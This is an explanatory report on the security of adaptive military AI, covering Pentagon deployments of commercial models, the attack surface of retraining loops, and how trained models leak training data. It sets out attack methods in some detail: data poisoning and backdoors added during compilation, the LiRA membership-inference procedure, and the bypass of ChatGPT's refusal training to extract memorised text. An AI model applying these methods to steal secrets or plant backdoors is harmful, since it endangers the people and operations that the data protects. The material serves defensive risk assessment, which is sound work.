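# Securing adaptive military AI against data theft and the decryption of classified communications

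## Adaptive military AI, classified data and encryption

Adaptive AI means a system whose model changes after deployment, through periodic retraining or through continual learning from new data. Armed forces want such systems because the conditions they operate in change. For example, an opponent may fit a radar with a new waveform, hide its vehicles under a new kind of netting or change the code words in its radio traffic, and a model trained last year will have had no data on any of these. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent operational data, but much of that data is secret, and training leaves traces of it in the model. The model is then sent over networks to other bases and installed on vehicles and aircraft that an enemy may capture. Assessing this risk requires some terms from machine learning, the handling of classified information and cryptography.

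### How a model stores what it has learned

A model, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. To set the weights, training software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, and calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce that error. The list of changes is called the gradient. The software applies a scaled-down version of it, so that a weight of 0.3100 might become 0.3098, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Whatever a single document contributes ends up spread across many weights and mixed with the contributions of other documents, so nobody can remove it by deleting part of the file.

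Most organisations fine-tune an existing large model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. An intelligence agency might fine-tune a general language model on fifty thousand of its own reports. If the agency lets every weight change, the result is a new file as large as the old one. A less demanding option is to leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what the large model does. One common method is low-rank adaptation. A table of weights in a large model might measure 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method trains two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together the smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers, under one per cent of the original. An adapter is therefore small enough to send over a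 poor radio link, and one base model can serve several units with a different adapter for each. However, this small file also contains what the model learned from the secret reports.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question. The model computes the answer from its weights, which don't change during inference, and from its context, which is the question and any text that the user or the software supplies with it. The context disappears when the session ends, unless some part of the system logs it.

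### Four designs

The simplest arrangement is a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after delivery. It has no information about events since its training except what users paste into the context. The supplier may replace it with a newer version, but that version contains nothing from the customer's operations. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT treats user data this way. It keeps the data within its own environment and does not use it to train models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*.

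Retrieval-augmented generation lets a frozen model use current information without further training by looking up documents. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts each question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's context. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most*, illustrates this with an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq and asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software retrieves recent classified reports from a library that holds only documents relevant to her tasks, and a commercial model running on secure servers writes the answer. If she asked about China, the system would find no classified reports, because neither the library nor the model's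 training data contains them. Many such systems also erase questions and answers at the end of a session.

Lookup is useful for protecting secrets because deleting a document from the library removes it from the system, provided no log or cache holds a copy. It is less effective for teaching a skill. A retrieved report can supply a ship count, but it will not do much for an image recogniser that needs thousands of labelled pictures to learn to identify a new type of launcher.

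That kind of improvement requires a periodically retrained model. Engineers gather operational data, clean and label it, fine-tune the model in a data centre, test the result and send it out as an update. In this report, an update is any change to a deployed model's weights, whether sent as a whole model, an adapter or a set of gradients. The model is frozen between updates, which gives people time to inspect the next version before anyone relies on it.

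A model that learns continually in the field has no such interval. It adjusts its weights as data arrives, perhaps on the aircraft or vehicle that carries it. A system that recognises jamming signals could adapt within a single flight. Initially identical copies of the model then come to differ, and each holds traces of its own missions. In federated learning, a related arrangement, devices keep their data and send only gradients or weight changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model.

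A system is adaptive, as the term is used here, if it is periodically retrained or learns continually, but not if it only looks up documents, even when its answers are up to date. A system can also combine these methods, for instance by giving a retrained model a library to consult.

### Classification, need-to-know and separated networks

The United States classifies information by the harm that its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. A clearance lets a person see material up to a given level, but the person also needs a reason to see each item, a requirement called need-to-know. The most sensitive sources and programmes are further protected by compartments, each with its own list of authorised people, so two officers with the same clearance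 may be unable to read each other's files.

This scheme is hard to apply to AI models. A filing system can check whether a reader may see each document, but a model's weights blend all the documents it was trained on. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," the former CIA analyst Emily Harding told German, who describes the same dilemma in companies with trade secrets. The leakage that can result between users with different clearances is a separate problem. US rules also allow officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something new, and a document that restates classified information inherits the classification of its source. The natural reading of these rules is that a model trained on Secret reports is itself Secret until someone with the authority decides otherwise.

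The levels run on separate networks. US forces use NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret, with guarded gateways where data has to cross. Moving a file up to a more secret network is usually easier than bringing one down, because a file coming down may carry secrets. A commercial model can therefore be imported into a classified network, but anything learned there is hard to move out.

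The Pentagon uses a parallel scale for cloud services, called impact levels, which set how sensitive the data in a given hosting environment may be. IL5 is the highest authorisation for unclassified but sensitive data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). IL6 handles information up to Secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified*, 2026). IL7 is only a semi-official label (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified*, 2026). The numbering has gaps because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels.

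| Impact level | What the environment may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled records |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data from national security systems |
| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret |
| IL7 | The most highly classified systems |

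"National security system" is a US legal category for systems that carry classified or military-critical information. A system can qualify without holding any classified files, which is why the term appears at IL5.

All of these controls depend on correct labels, and the Pentagon is unhappy with how it produces them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported in October on a trial of AI in the classification process. According to the memo behind the trial, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. If the trial leads to routine use, AI will help decide which documents other AI systems may read.

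### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The standard method, AES, is fast enough for whole disks and video streams, and a 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, far too many to try. The difficulty is getting the key to the recipient without an eavesdropper seeing it.

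Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The older public-key methods rely on problems such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum algorithms are intended to replace these methods. Because public-key methods are slow, two machines generally use them only at the start of a session, to agree on a fresh symmetric key that encrypts everything else. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange and later breaks the public-key step can recover the symmetric key and read the rest.

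Digital signatures use a key pair to verify a file rather than conceal it. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the file came from the key's owner and that nobody has altered it since. An aircraft can therefore confirm that a signed update came from the right depot, but the check doesn't show whether the training data was sound.

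An adapter sent from that depot to the aircraft passes through three states. On the depot's disk it is data at rest, and symmetric encryption protects it as long as the key is stored elsewhere. On the radio link it is data in transit, encrypted with a key that the two ends have agreed on. Once the aircraft's computer loads it and runs the model, it is data in use. Encrypting disks and radio links doesn't protect data in use, because an ordinary processor can calculate only with decrypted numbers. The weights are therefore readable in memory, along with the user's question and any documents the software has fetched.

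### Commercial models on Pentagon networks

The largest deployment of AI in the US forces is on unclassified systems. On 9 December 2025 the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models (War Department, 2025). It started with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for IL5 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform in February 2026, but the model went live only on 31 August, together with Grok from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. By then the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, though the user count is weak evidence of how much work the models do.

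Officials give differing accounts of that. In May the department said that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect other software, and that work taking twenty minutes with a commercial model at home took four hours on government systems. Access may vary by office. The Pentagon's AI office, which trains staff on the platform, has changed its name from CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

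At the start of 2026, the Pentagon depended heavily on one company for AI on its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude, provided through the software firm Palantir, was the only leading commercial model available there. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that it was the only model available, but SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier for the Dept* mentions another tool, CamoGPT, that processes Secret information on SIPRNet. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has since called sole reliance on one model a mistake.

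The arrangement ended in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In February the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that using a range of suppliers protects against "vendor lock". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still settling contract details that day. Michael told Vincent that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish the move that month.

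Most details of how these models run in practice are not public, but OpenAI has published part of its terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, with no models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. OpenAI also runs and updates the safety classifiers, smaller models that check how people use the main one. So an outside company keeps changing parts of the system after deployment, even where the main model learns nothing from its users. The ban on edge deployment also rules out learning on board a vehicle under that contract, at least as OpenAI described it in February.

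### The plan to train on classified data

On 17 March 2026 James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, language models could until then read classified data but did not learn from it. They were already answering questions in classified settings, including about targets in Iran. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

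Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would train on the classified material in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department meant to measure first how well models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Training on the classified material would absorb surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model's weights, periodically or at least once. The secrets would then be in the weights as well as in the library in German's example, from which an administrator can withdraw a document.

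Public documents do not show whether such training has begun. The May announcement covers deployment but does not mention training. ChatGPT's exclusion of user data from training applies to the unclassified platform, so it does not show how data on the classified networks is treated. The contracts might clarify this, but in July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about them beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July.

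An agency could also start training without a company's involvement. NVIDIA and Palantir offer government agencies open models, whose weights the customer can download, and NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises that customers can fine-tune them. An agency with such a model and enough processors could train it on Secret reports inside its own network, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

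## Why repeated updating gives attackers more openings

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's attack surface as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can put something in or take something out. A frozen model already has such points at its sensors, keyboard and maintenance port. Retraining adds a route that carries field data in one direction and new weights in the other.

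The US Navy runs a loop of this kind in Project AMMO, which updates the mine-detection models on underwater drones. In May, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reported a contract worth up to $99.7 million for Domino Data Lab, whose software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and push corrections. An update for such a drone serves here as an example of the general case. The attacks described at each stage are possible in any loop of this design, but are not known incidents in the Navy's programme.

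### One update, stage by stage

The drone first collects data with sonar and cameras. An enemy who captures it gets both the recordings and the current model. The enemy can also alter the data without touching the drone, by laying a few dozen harmless objects shaped like mines where it will pass. Recordings of these objects could end up in the next training set. The recordings then travel to shore, over a radio link or on a drive that a crew removes from the recovered drone. An eavesdropper may copy the transmission, or a thief may take the drive. Jamming can also distort the training set, because if no recordings arrive from one strait, the next model learns nothing about the mines there.

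Storage on shore holds data from many missions, so an intruder can steal years of surveys at once. The intruder may also edit files that someone has already checked. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a signed database that accepts only additions, and says to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. Analysts then label the data, marking each sonar shadow as a mine, a rock or a wreck. Stolen labels show which mines the navy can recognise. Changing a label from "mine" to "rock" doesn't alter the image file, so the file's fingerprint will still match. In The Forge, an Australian Defence website, Shaza Arif names sensors, communication links and the points where forces store and label data as possible targets.

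Training gathers the most valuable material on one server, which holds the decrypted recordings and both the old and new weights. The server also runs software from many suppliers, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that a flaw in one component could expose training data, degrade the system or run malicious code. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists tampering with the training program as one way to make a finished model leak its training data. An attacker who can't copy files off the server might therefore extract the data from the model after the navy deploys it.

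Testers run the new model on recordings that they kept out of training. An enemy who steals this test set learns which mines the navy checks for and which it doesn't. Someone who can edit the test set can make a bad model pass, and even a test that nobody has tampered with may miss the damage. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, had small language models learn from a stream of claims that included lies, and tested whether each round had damaged unrelated knowledge. The tests slowed learning but didn't filter out the lies, because a lie about one fact barely affected the others. A recogniser that has learned to ignore one type of mine could likewise pass tests on other types.

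Engineers package the approved model by compiling it for the drone's processor and signing it. A thief at this stage would want the signing key even more than the model. Compilation also changes the file after testing. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points to research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen input. An attacker can add a backdoor during compilation, bypassing every safeguard on the data and the training.

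Distribution puts copies of the model in many places. If the training recordings were Secret, every drone now carries Secret material into waters that the enemy can reach. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency, urged developers to guard trained models as closely as the data used to train them, as Strout reported in *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). Anyone who collects successive releases can also compare them. An attacker who can't forge a release may still delay it, which keeps the drone on a version with a known flaw. After installation the weights sit in the drone's memory, and Kiribuchi and colleagues note that an attacker with physical access to that memory may be able to read or corrupt them.

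Monitoring the drone in the field informs the next update, but it also gives attackers openings. The drone's logs show where it went and what it misidentified, so a thief could use them to find its blind spots. An attacker could also send false reports of failure to prompt engineers to retrain on data the attacker has prepared, or suppress real reports to keep a bad model in service. NSA's rule of thumb for telling sabotage from drift (the natural departure of field conditions from the training data) is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule is unreliable in wartime, because a patient attacker can alter data gradually and an enemy who lays a new type of mine causes an abrupt change without interfering with the data.

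### Three designs compared

Frozen, periodically retrained and continually learning systems differ in how often they go round this loop, and in how much of it people supervise.

| | Frozen | Periodically retrained | Continually learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the weights change | Only when the supplier replaces the model | At each release, for example monthly | As data arrives, perhaps within one mission |
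| Field data that can reach the weights | None | Batches that people have selected and labelled | Whatever the sensors or users supply, unless a filter stops it |
| Boundary crossings | One delivery per version | The whole loop at every release | Few if learning stays on board; many if copies share what they learn |
| Time for checks | Months before delivery | Days or weeks between releases | Seconds or minutes, so the checks are automatic |
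| Reach of one bad change | Every copy, if it was in the original | Every copy that receives the release | One copy, unless the copies share updates |
| What the enemy faces | The same model for years | A fixed model until the next release | A model that keeps changing |

### The argument and its premises

The case against frequent updating rests on three claims:

1. Each update moves data or weights across security boundaries.
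2. An attacker can attempt theft or alteration at every crossing.
3. An adaptive system makes more crossings than a frozen one and leaves less time to check each of them.

If all of them hold, an adaptive system is more likely than a frozen one to be compromised during its service life, other things being equal.

The mine-hunting loop supports the claim about crossings for any model that engineers retrain on shore, but supports it less well for a model that learns on board. NCSC notes that continual learning can take place on a device without the updated model leaving it. Nothing is then sent home, stored centrally or distributed. The one remaining crossing is a dangerous one, because data from surroundings that the enemy can influence goes straight into the weights.

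Almost by definition, an attacker can attempt something at every crossing, but the number of crossings is a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed. A courier with an encrypted drive counts as one crossing, and so does a public internet connection. The risk depends on how well people guard each crossing.

The claim about time has better support. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new model, which may need tests as rigorous as those done before the original release. The agency had already warned in 2022 that security needs to be reassessed whenever continual learning produces a new version, which "could be several times per day", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*.

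Project AMMO shows the pressure to update models quickly. Updating the drones' models once took up to six months, and Domino Data Lab told Reuters that it had cut this to days. The company's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* says retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. These are a vendor's figures, but the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, also found a drop from six months to a few days, Verdict reported. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for another supplier to the project, lists adversarial activity as one reason to redeploy models quickly. The same activity is also a reason to check the updates.

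A faster update cycle doesn't have to mean weaker checks. According to Domino Data Lab, software updates used to follow the hardware maintenance schedule, and the Navy had to wait for a drone to return before improving what it could recognise. Removing that wait doesn't weaken security, though shortening a review might. The headline figures don't show how much of the six days goes to testing.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether learning during use makes language models easier to attack. The researchers put four small open models through identical conversations that escalated step by step towards a request the models should refuse. In one condition the weights stayed fixed, and in the other the software updated an adapter after each message. Updating raised the attack's success rate by 13 percentage points on average, and from 15 to 31 per cent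 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the increase disappeared when the models answered the same messages but learned from different text, so it came largely from what they had learned rather than from updating itself. A filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request, but a detector for unsafe adaptation missed every successful attack on the one model it was tested on.

The simulated service discarded its adapter after each conversation, which limited the harm. A military system that kept its changes would carry any harmful ones into later missions. How far the result extends from chat models to sonar is unknown.

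### How the risk accumulates

More frequent retraining raises the cumulative risk of compromise. If each cycle has an independent probability *p* of compromise, the chance of at least one compromise in *n* cycles is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If, for illustration, *p* is 0.1 per cent and the system is in service for five years, monthly retraining gives 60 cycles and a risk of about 6 per cent. Daily retraining gives 1,825 cycles and a risk of about 84 per cent. To reduce the daily system's risk to 6 per cent, its operators would have to cut the probability of compromise per cycle to about one-thirtieth of its original value.

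Independence here means that the outcome of one cycle does not affect the next. Real cycles share servers, keys, suppliers and staff, so they tend to share flaws too. Suppose that nine pipelines in ten never fail, while the tenth has a hidden flaw that gives it a 1 per cent chance of compromise per cycle. The average risk per cycle is still 0.1 per cent, but the five-year risk for a pipeline picked at random is now about 4.5 per cent with monthly cycles and 10 per cent with daily ones. Daily updating is therefore about twice as risky as monthly updating, rather than fourteen times as risky under independence, because extra cycles add no risk to the nine pipelines without the flaw.

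However, the expected number of compromised cycles stays at about 1.8 per pipeline over five years of daily updates. All of them now occur in the flawed tenth of pipelines, which average roughly 18 each. An intruder who stays in the training server for a year produces this pattern, because one break-in compromises hundreds of cycles.

One attack can also make another easier. In the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) cite work in which corrupted training data made it easier to work out which records a model had learned from. They call it "inadequate" to treat each attack as independent. One attack can also hinder another, as in a case they cite where a planted backdoor made a model harder to copy.

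The assumption that *p* is constant is just as doubtful. A daily cycle handles perhaps a thirtieth of a month's data, so each cycle exposes less to theft, but people also have less time to review the data. A single number also combines the risk of an altered model, which engineers can replace with an earlier version, with the risk of a stolen recording, which they can't get back.

### What a frozen system risks

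Avoiding updates is also risky. The NSA describes the loss of accuracy through drift as natural and expected, and says operators need to update models regularly because small losses can grow into large ones that are hard to correct. A Domino executive gave Stone the example of drones trained to detect Russian mines in the Baltic that the Navy then needs to detect Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He said they could be ready in a week instead of a year. He was selling the faster option, but even if his numbers are wrong, a drone that misses a new type of mine fails at its job, whether or not anyone has stolen or altered anything.

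A frozen model also keeps its known flaws. Once an enemy finds a coating or shape that hides a mine from the recogniser, the trick works on every drone until the model is replaced. NCSC counts this in favour of continual learning, which gives attackers a "moving target". The benefit is limited because an update unrelated to the trick may leave it working.

Freezing a model's weights does not stop the attack surface from growing. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, argues that GenAI.mil's growth gives a hostile service more credentials, stored projects and software connections to probe. These would increase even if no model on the platform learned from its users.

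Exposure also depends heavily on how the model is updated. A navy could carry drives ashore by hand, train on a closed network, run the new model beside the old one for two weeks, and keep the old one ready in case of trouble. NCSC recommends parallel testing and the ability to roll back. Sixty such cycles might well expose less than a single month in which drones learn from everything they encounter and share it by radio. However, this method is slower, and the delay matters more the faster the enemy changes.

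### Where the argument holds

The argument that repeated updating gives attackers more openings applies in full to a fleet whose vehicles learn continually and share what they learn. Each vehicle adds network transfers, checks have to be automatic, and a bad lesson can spread before anyone notices it. Vehicles that learn alone make few such transfers, and may send less over networks than vehicles that receive monthly releases. There is still just as little time to check what they learn, but the damage from a corrupted model stays with one vehicle.

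Periodically retraining a model requires extra transfers between networks, but commanders can choose a schedule that leaves time to check them. Monthly releases from an isolated network leave time for human review, most of which is lost if a commander demands daily releases. A frozen model keeps operational secrets out of its weights, so it is the better choice where conditions change slowly. Conditions in mine warfare don't seem to change slowly, so periodic retraining on an isolated network seems easier to defend there than either a frozen model or constant updating.

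## How a trained model can give away its training data

Training a model on an isolated network contains secret reports only until a copy of the model leaves, which happens every time a crew installs an update on a drone. Someone who captures that copy, or can merely query it, may be able to recover the reports from it. Researchers have tested this mostly on public data, with success rates from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending largely on how often a record appeared in the training data.

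### Four concepts and one patrol report

Suppose a brigade fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 patrol reports, one of which reads, "Patrol 14 crossed the ford at 0340 and met source Heron at the pump house."

A model memorises a specific training example when it stores the example in its weights in a way that allows it to be recovered. If the model has memorised this report, it gives the words "source Heron at the pump house" a much higher probability after the first half of the sentence than it would if it hadn't been trained on the report. Memorisation is a property of the model that attackers can exploit in several ways.

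Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record. For example, an enemy who fed a brigade a false tip through a double agent could test the tip's text against the brigade's model to learn whether the tip had reached the brigade's files.

Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce records from its training data. For example, an attacker types "Patrol 14 crossed the ford at 0340 and met", and the model completes the sentence with the source and the meeting place. This is usually more serious than membership inference because it reveals record contents the attacker did not already know.

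Model inversion means reconstructing typical or particular training inputs from a model's outputs or weights. If the brigade has also trained the model to sort reports into categories, including "informant meeting", an attacker could search for the text that the model most confidently puts in that category. The result might be a jumble of references to fords, pump houses and early hours that matches no single report but still shows where and when the brigade meets its informants.

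Writers distinguish inversion from extraction in different ways. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses "inversion" only for recovering aggregate details of a class. Kiribuchi and colleagues list the reconstruction of training data as a separate attack, while NIST puts both under one heading.

### Why a model is more confident about records it has seen

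Training software measures a model's error on a record as −log *c*, where *c* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. For a language model, the right answer is the next word in the text. Each pass over the patrol report changes the weights to raise *c* for that report's exact words. For reports outside the training data, *c* rises only to the extent that they resemble the reports in it, so on average the model is more confident about records it was trained on.

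An attacker can't identify training records by low error alone, because some records are easy to predict. Any model trained on military text will give a high probability to "nothing to report", whether or not it was trained on that particular report. Carlini and colleagues therefore designed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which accounts for how hard each record is to predict.

The attacker first collects data similar to the target's and trains many "shadow models" on random samples of it, half of them with the record in question and half without. The attacker then notes each shadow model's confidence in the record and converts it to φ = log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). This conversion spreads out the values close to 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The shadow models that trained on the record give one curve, with mean μ<sub>in</sub> and variance σ<sub>in</sub>², and the others give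 a second, with mean μ<sub>out</sub> and variance σ<sub>out</sub>². Finally, the attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence to φ in the same way and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = *f*(φ; μ<sub>in</sub>, σ<sub>in</sub>²) / *f*(φ; μ<sub>out</sub>, σ<sub>out</sub>²)

Here *f* is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance. If Λ exceeds a threshold the attacker has chosen, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

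In an invented example, shadow models that trained on the report about Heron average φ = 4 (a confidence of about 98 per cent) and the others average φ = 1 (73 per cent), with a variance of 1 in both groups. The brigade's model has a confidence of 97 per cent, so φ is about 3.5 and Λ is about 19, which is strong evidence that the model trained on the report. For a routine report, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same confidence of 97 per cent then gives a Λ of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

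### Why false positives matter most

The true-positive rate is the share of real training records that an attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a record lowers both. Many early studies reported plain accuracy instead, and Carlini and colleagues show why that is misleading by comparing two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. Only the first is useful to a spy.

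Their experiments show the same effect. On a classifier of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, an attack that flags records with low error was right about 60 per cent of the time, but found none of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. LiRA, with 256 shadow models, was only slightly more accurate, at 64 per cent, but found 8.4 per cent of the training images at the same false-positive rate. At that rate, it also found 27.6 per cent of the training images on a harder benchmark, and 1.4 per cent of the training data of a small language model trained on 20 passes through its Wikipedia text.

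How far an attacker can trust a positive result also depends on how rare training records are among the candidates. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, use the standard formula for precision, the share of flagged records that really are training records:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and π is the share of candidates that were in the training data. Suppose an enemy tests 100,000 intercepted messages, of which 1,000 were in the training data. With the CIFAR-10 rates, LiRA would flag 84 of the 1,000 correctly and 99 other messages wrongly, so more than half of the flagged messages would be false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, where Carlini and colleagues found 2.2 per cent of the training images, it would flag 22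 correctly and about one wrongly, giving the attacker fewer results but ones reliable enough to act on.

### Extraction from large language models

In 2021 a team including Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of verbatim passages of training data from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. AI companies later trained chatbots to be helpful and to decline some requests, which at first appeared to stop such leaks. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed this training with prompts that pushed ChatGPT out of its usual style of answering, for instance by asking it to repeat one word forever. Such attacks raise the rate of leakage by orders of magnitude, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026).

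Fine-tuning a model can also expose data from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of New York Times articles it had been trained on. An enemy who captures a military model's weights can fine-tune them too, so teaching the model to refuse questions about its sources is weak protection against such an enemy.

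Some apparent leaks are only good guesses, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence that it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the same test on training text and on similar text from outside the training data. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, had to complete the last ten tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 7.5 per cent of the endings from its training data, but also 1.8 per cent of the endings it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false. Longer passages are better evidence because they are harder to guess.

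When a model sees each record once in a huge collection, even strong attacks do poorly. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights on web text and attacked them with LiRA. They report the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. After one pass over the amount of text usual for a model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model and was 0.55 for the largest.

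Correctly inferring that a record was in the training data did not let the attacker read it. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million weights, 713 were training records. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting the easiest of these.

Repetition made membership inference easier. In a separate run with a model of the same size, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the training data to 0.80 after ten. Records used late in training were also more exposed than those used early. If the same is true of periodic retraining, the newest reports, which an enemy probably wants most, are the most exposed.

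### Extraction from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually involves less data and more repetition. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) varied the repetition. They trained adapters for four open models with one to two billion weights, using 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times in the data, and training made three passes over it. The attacker then gave the model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether that address or number appeared in the output.

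The attack almost never recovered secrets that appeared only once in the training data. At ten appearances, it recovered 64 per cent from Llama 3.2 1B and 88 per cent from Gemma 2 2B. It recovered almost none from Gemma 3 1B at ten appearances, but 62 per cent at 50. VaultGemma's original training had a formal privacy guarantee, but the attack still recovered 46 per cent at 50 appearances because the guarantee didn't cover data added later. To rule out the explanation that some secrets were easier to learn, the researchers also retrained Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at different counts. Recovery rose from zero at one appearance to 36 per cent at five and 90 per cent at ten.

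Membership tests were poor predictors of which secrets could be extracted. The best score predicted extraction with an AUC of 0.69, and a specialised membership test had an AUC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An agency that checks its model only with membership tests could therefore miss the records most at risk. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model, prevented every extraction that Noor and colleagues attempted, but it reduced accuracy.

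*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) found much faster leakage in two small models fine-tuned on 14,500 emails from the energy company Enron, plus 2,000 emails that contained phone numbers. When a number had appeared once in training, the attack recovered it 34 per cent of the time from Llama 3.2 1B and 45 per cent of the time from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After five appearances, the rates rose to 74 and 94 per cent.

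This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rate that Noor and colleagues found for the same Llama model. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the base models may already have contained some of the numbers. An employee's number may also recur in email signatures, so a number counted as appearing once may appear many times. Training settings could also explain some of the gap. The lower rate seems a better estimate for a secret that appears only once, while the higher rate may be closer for an office archive.

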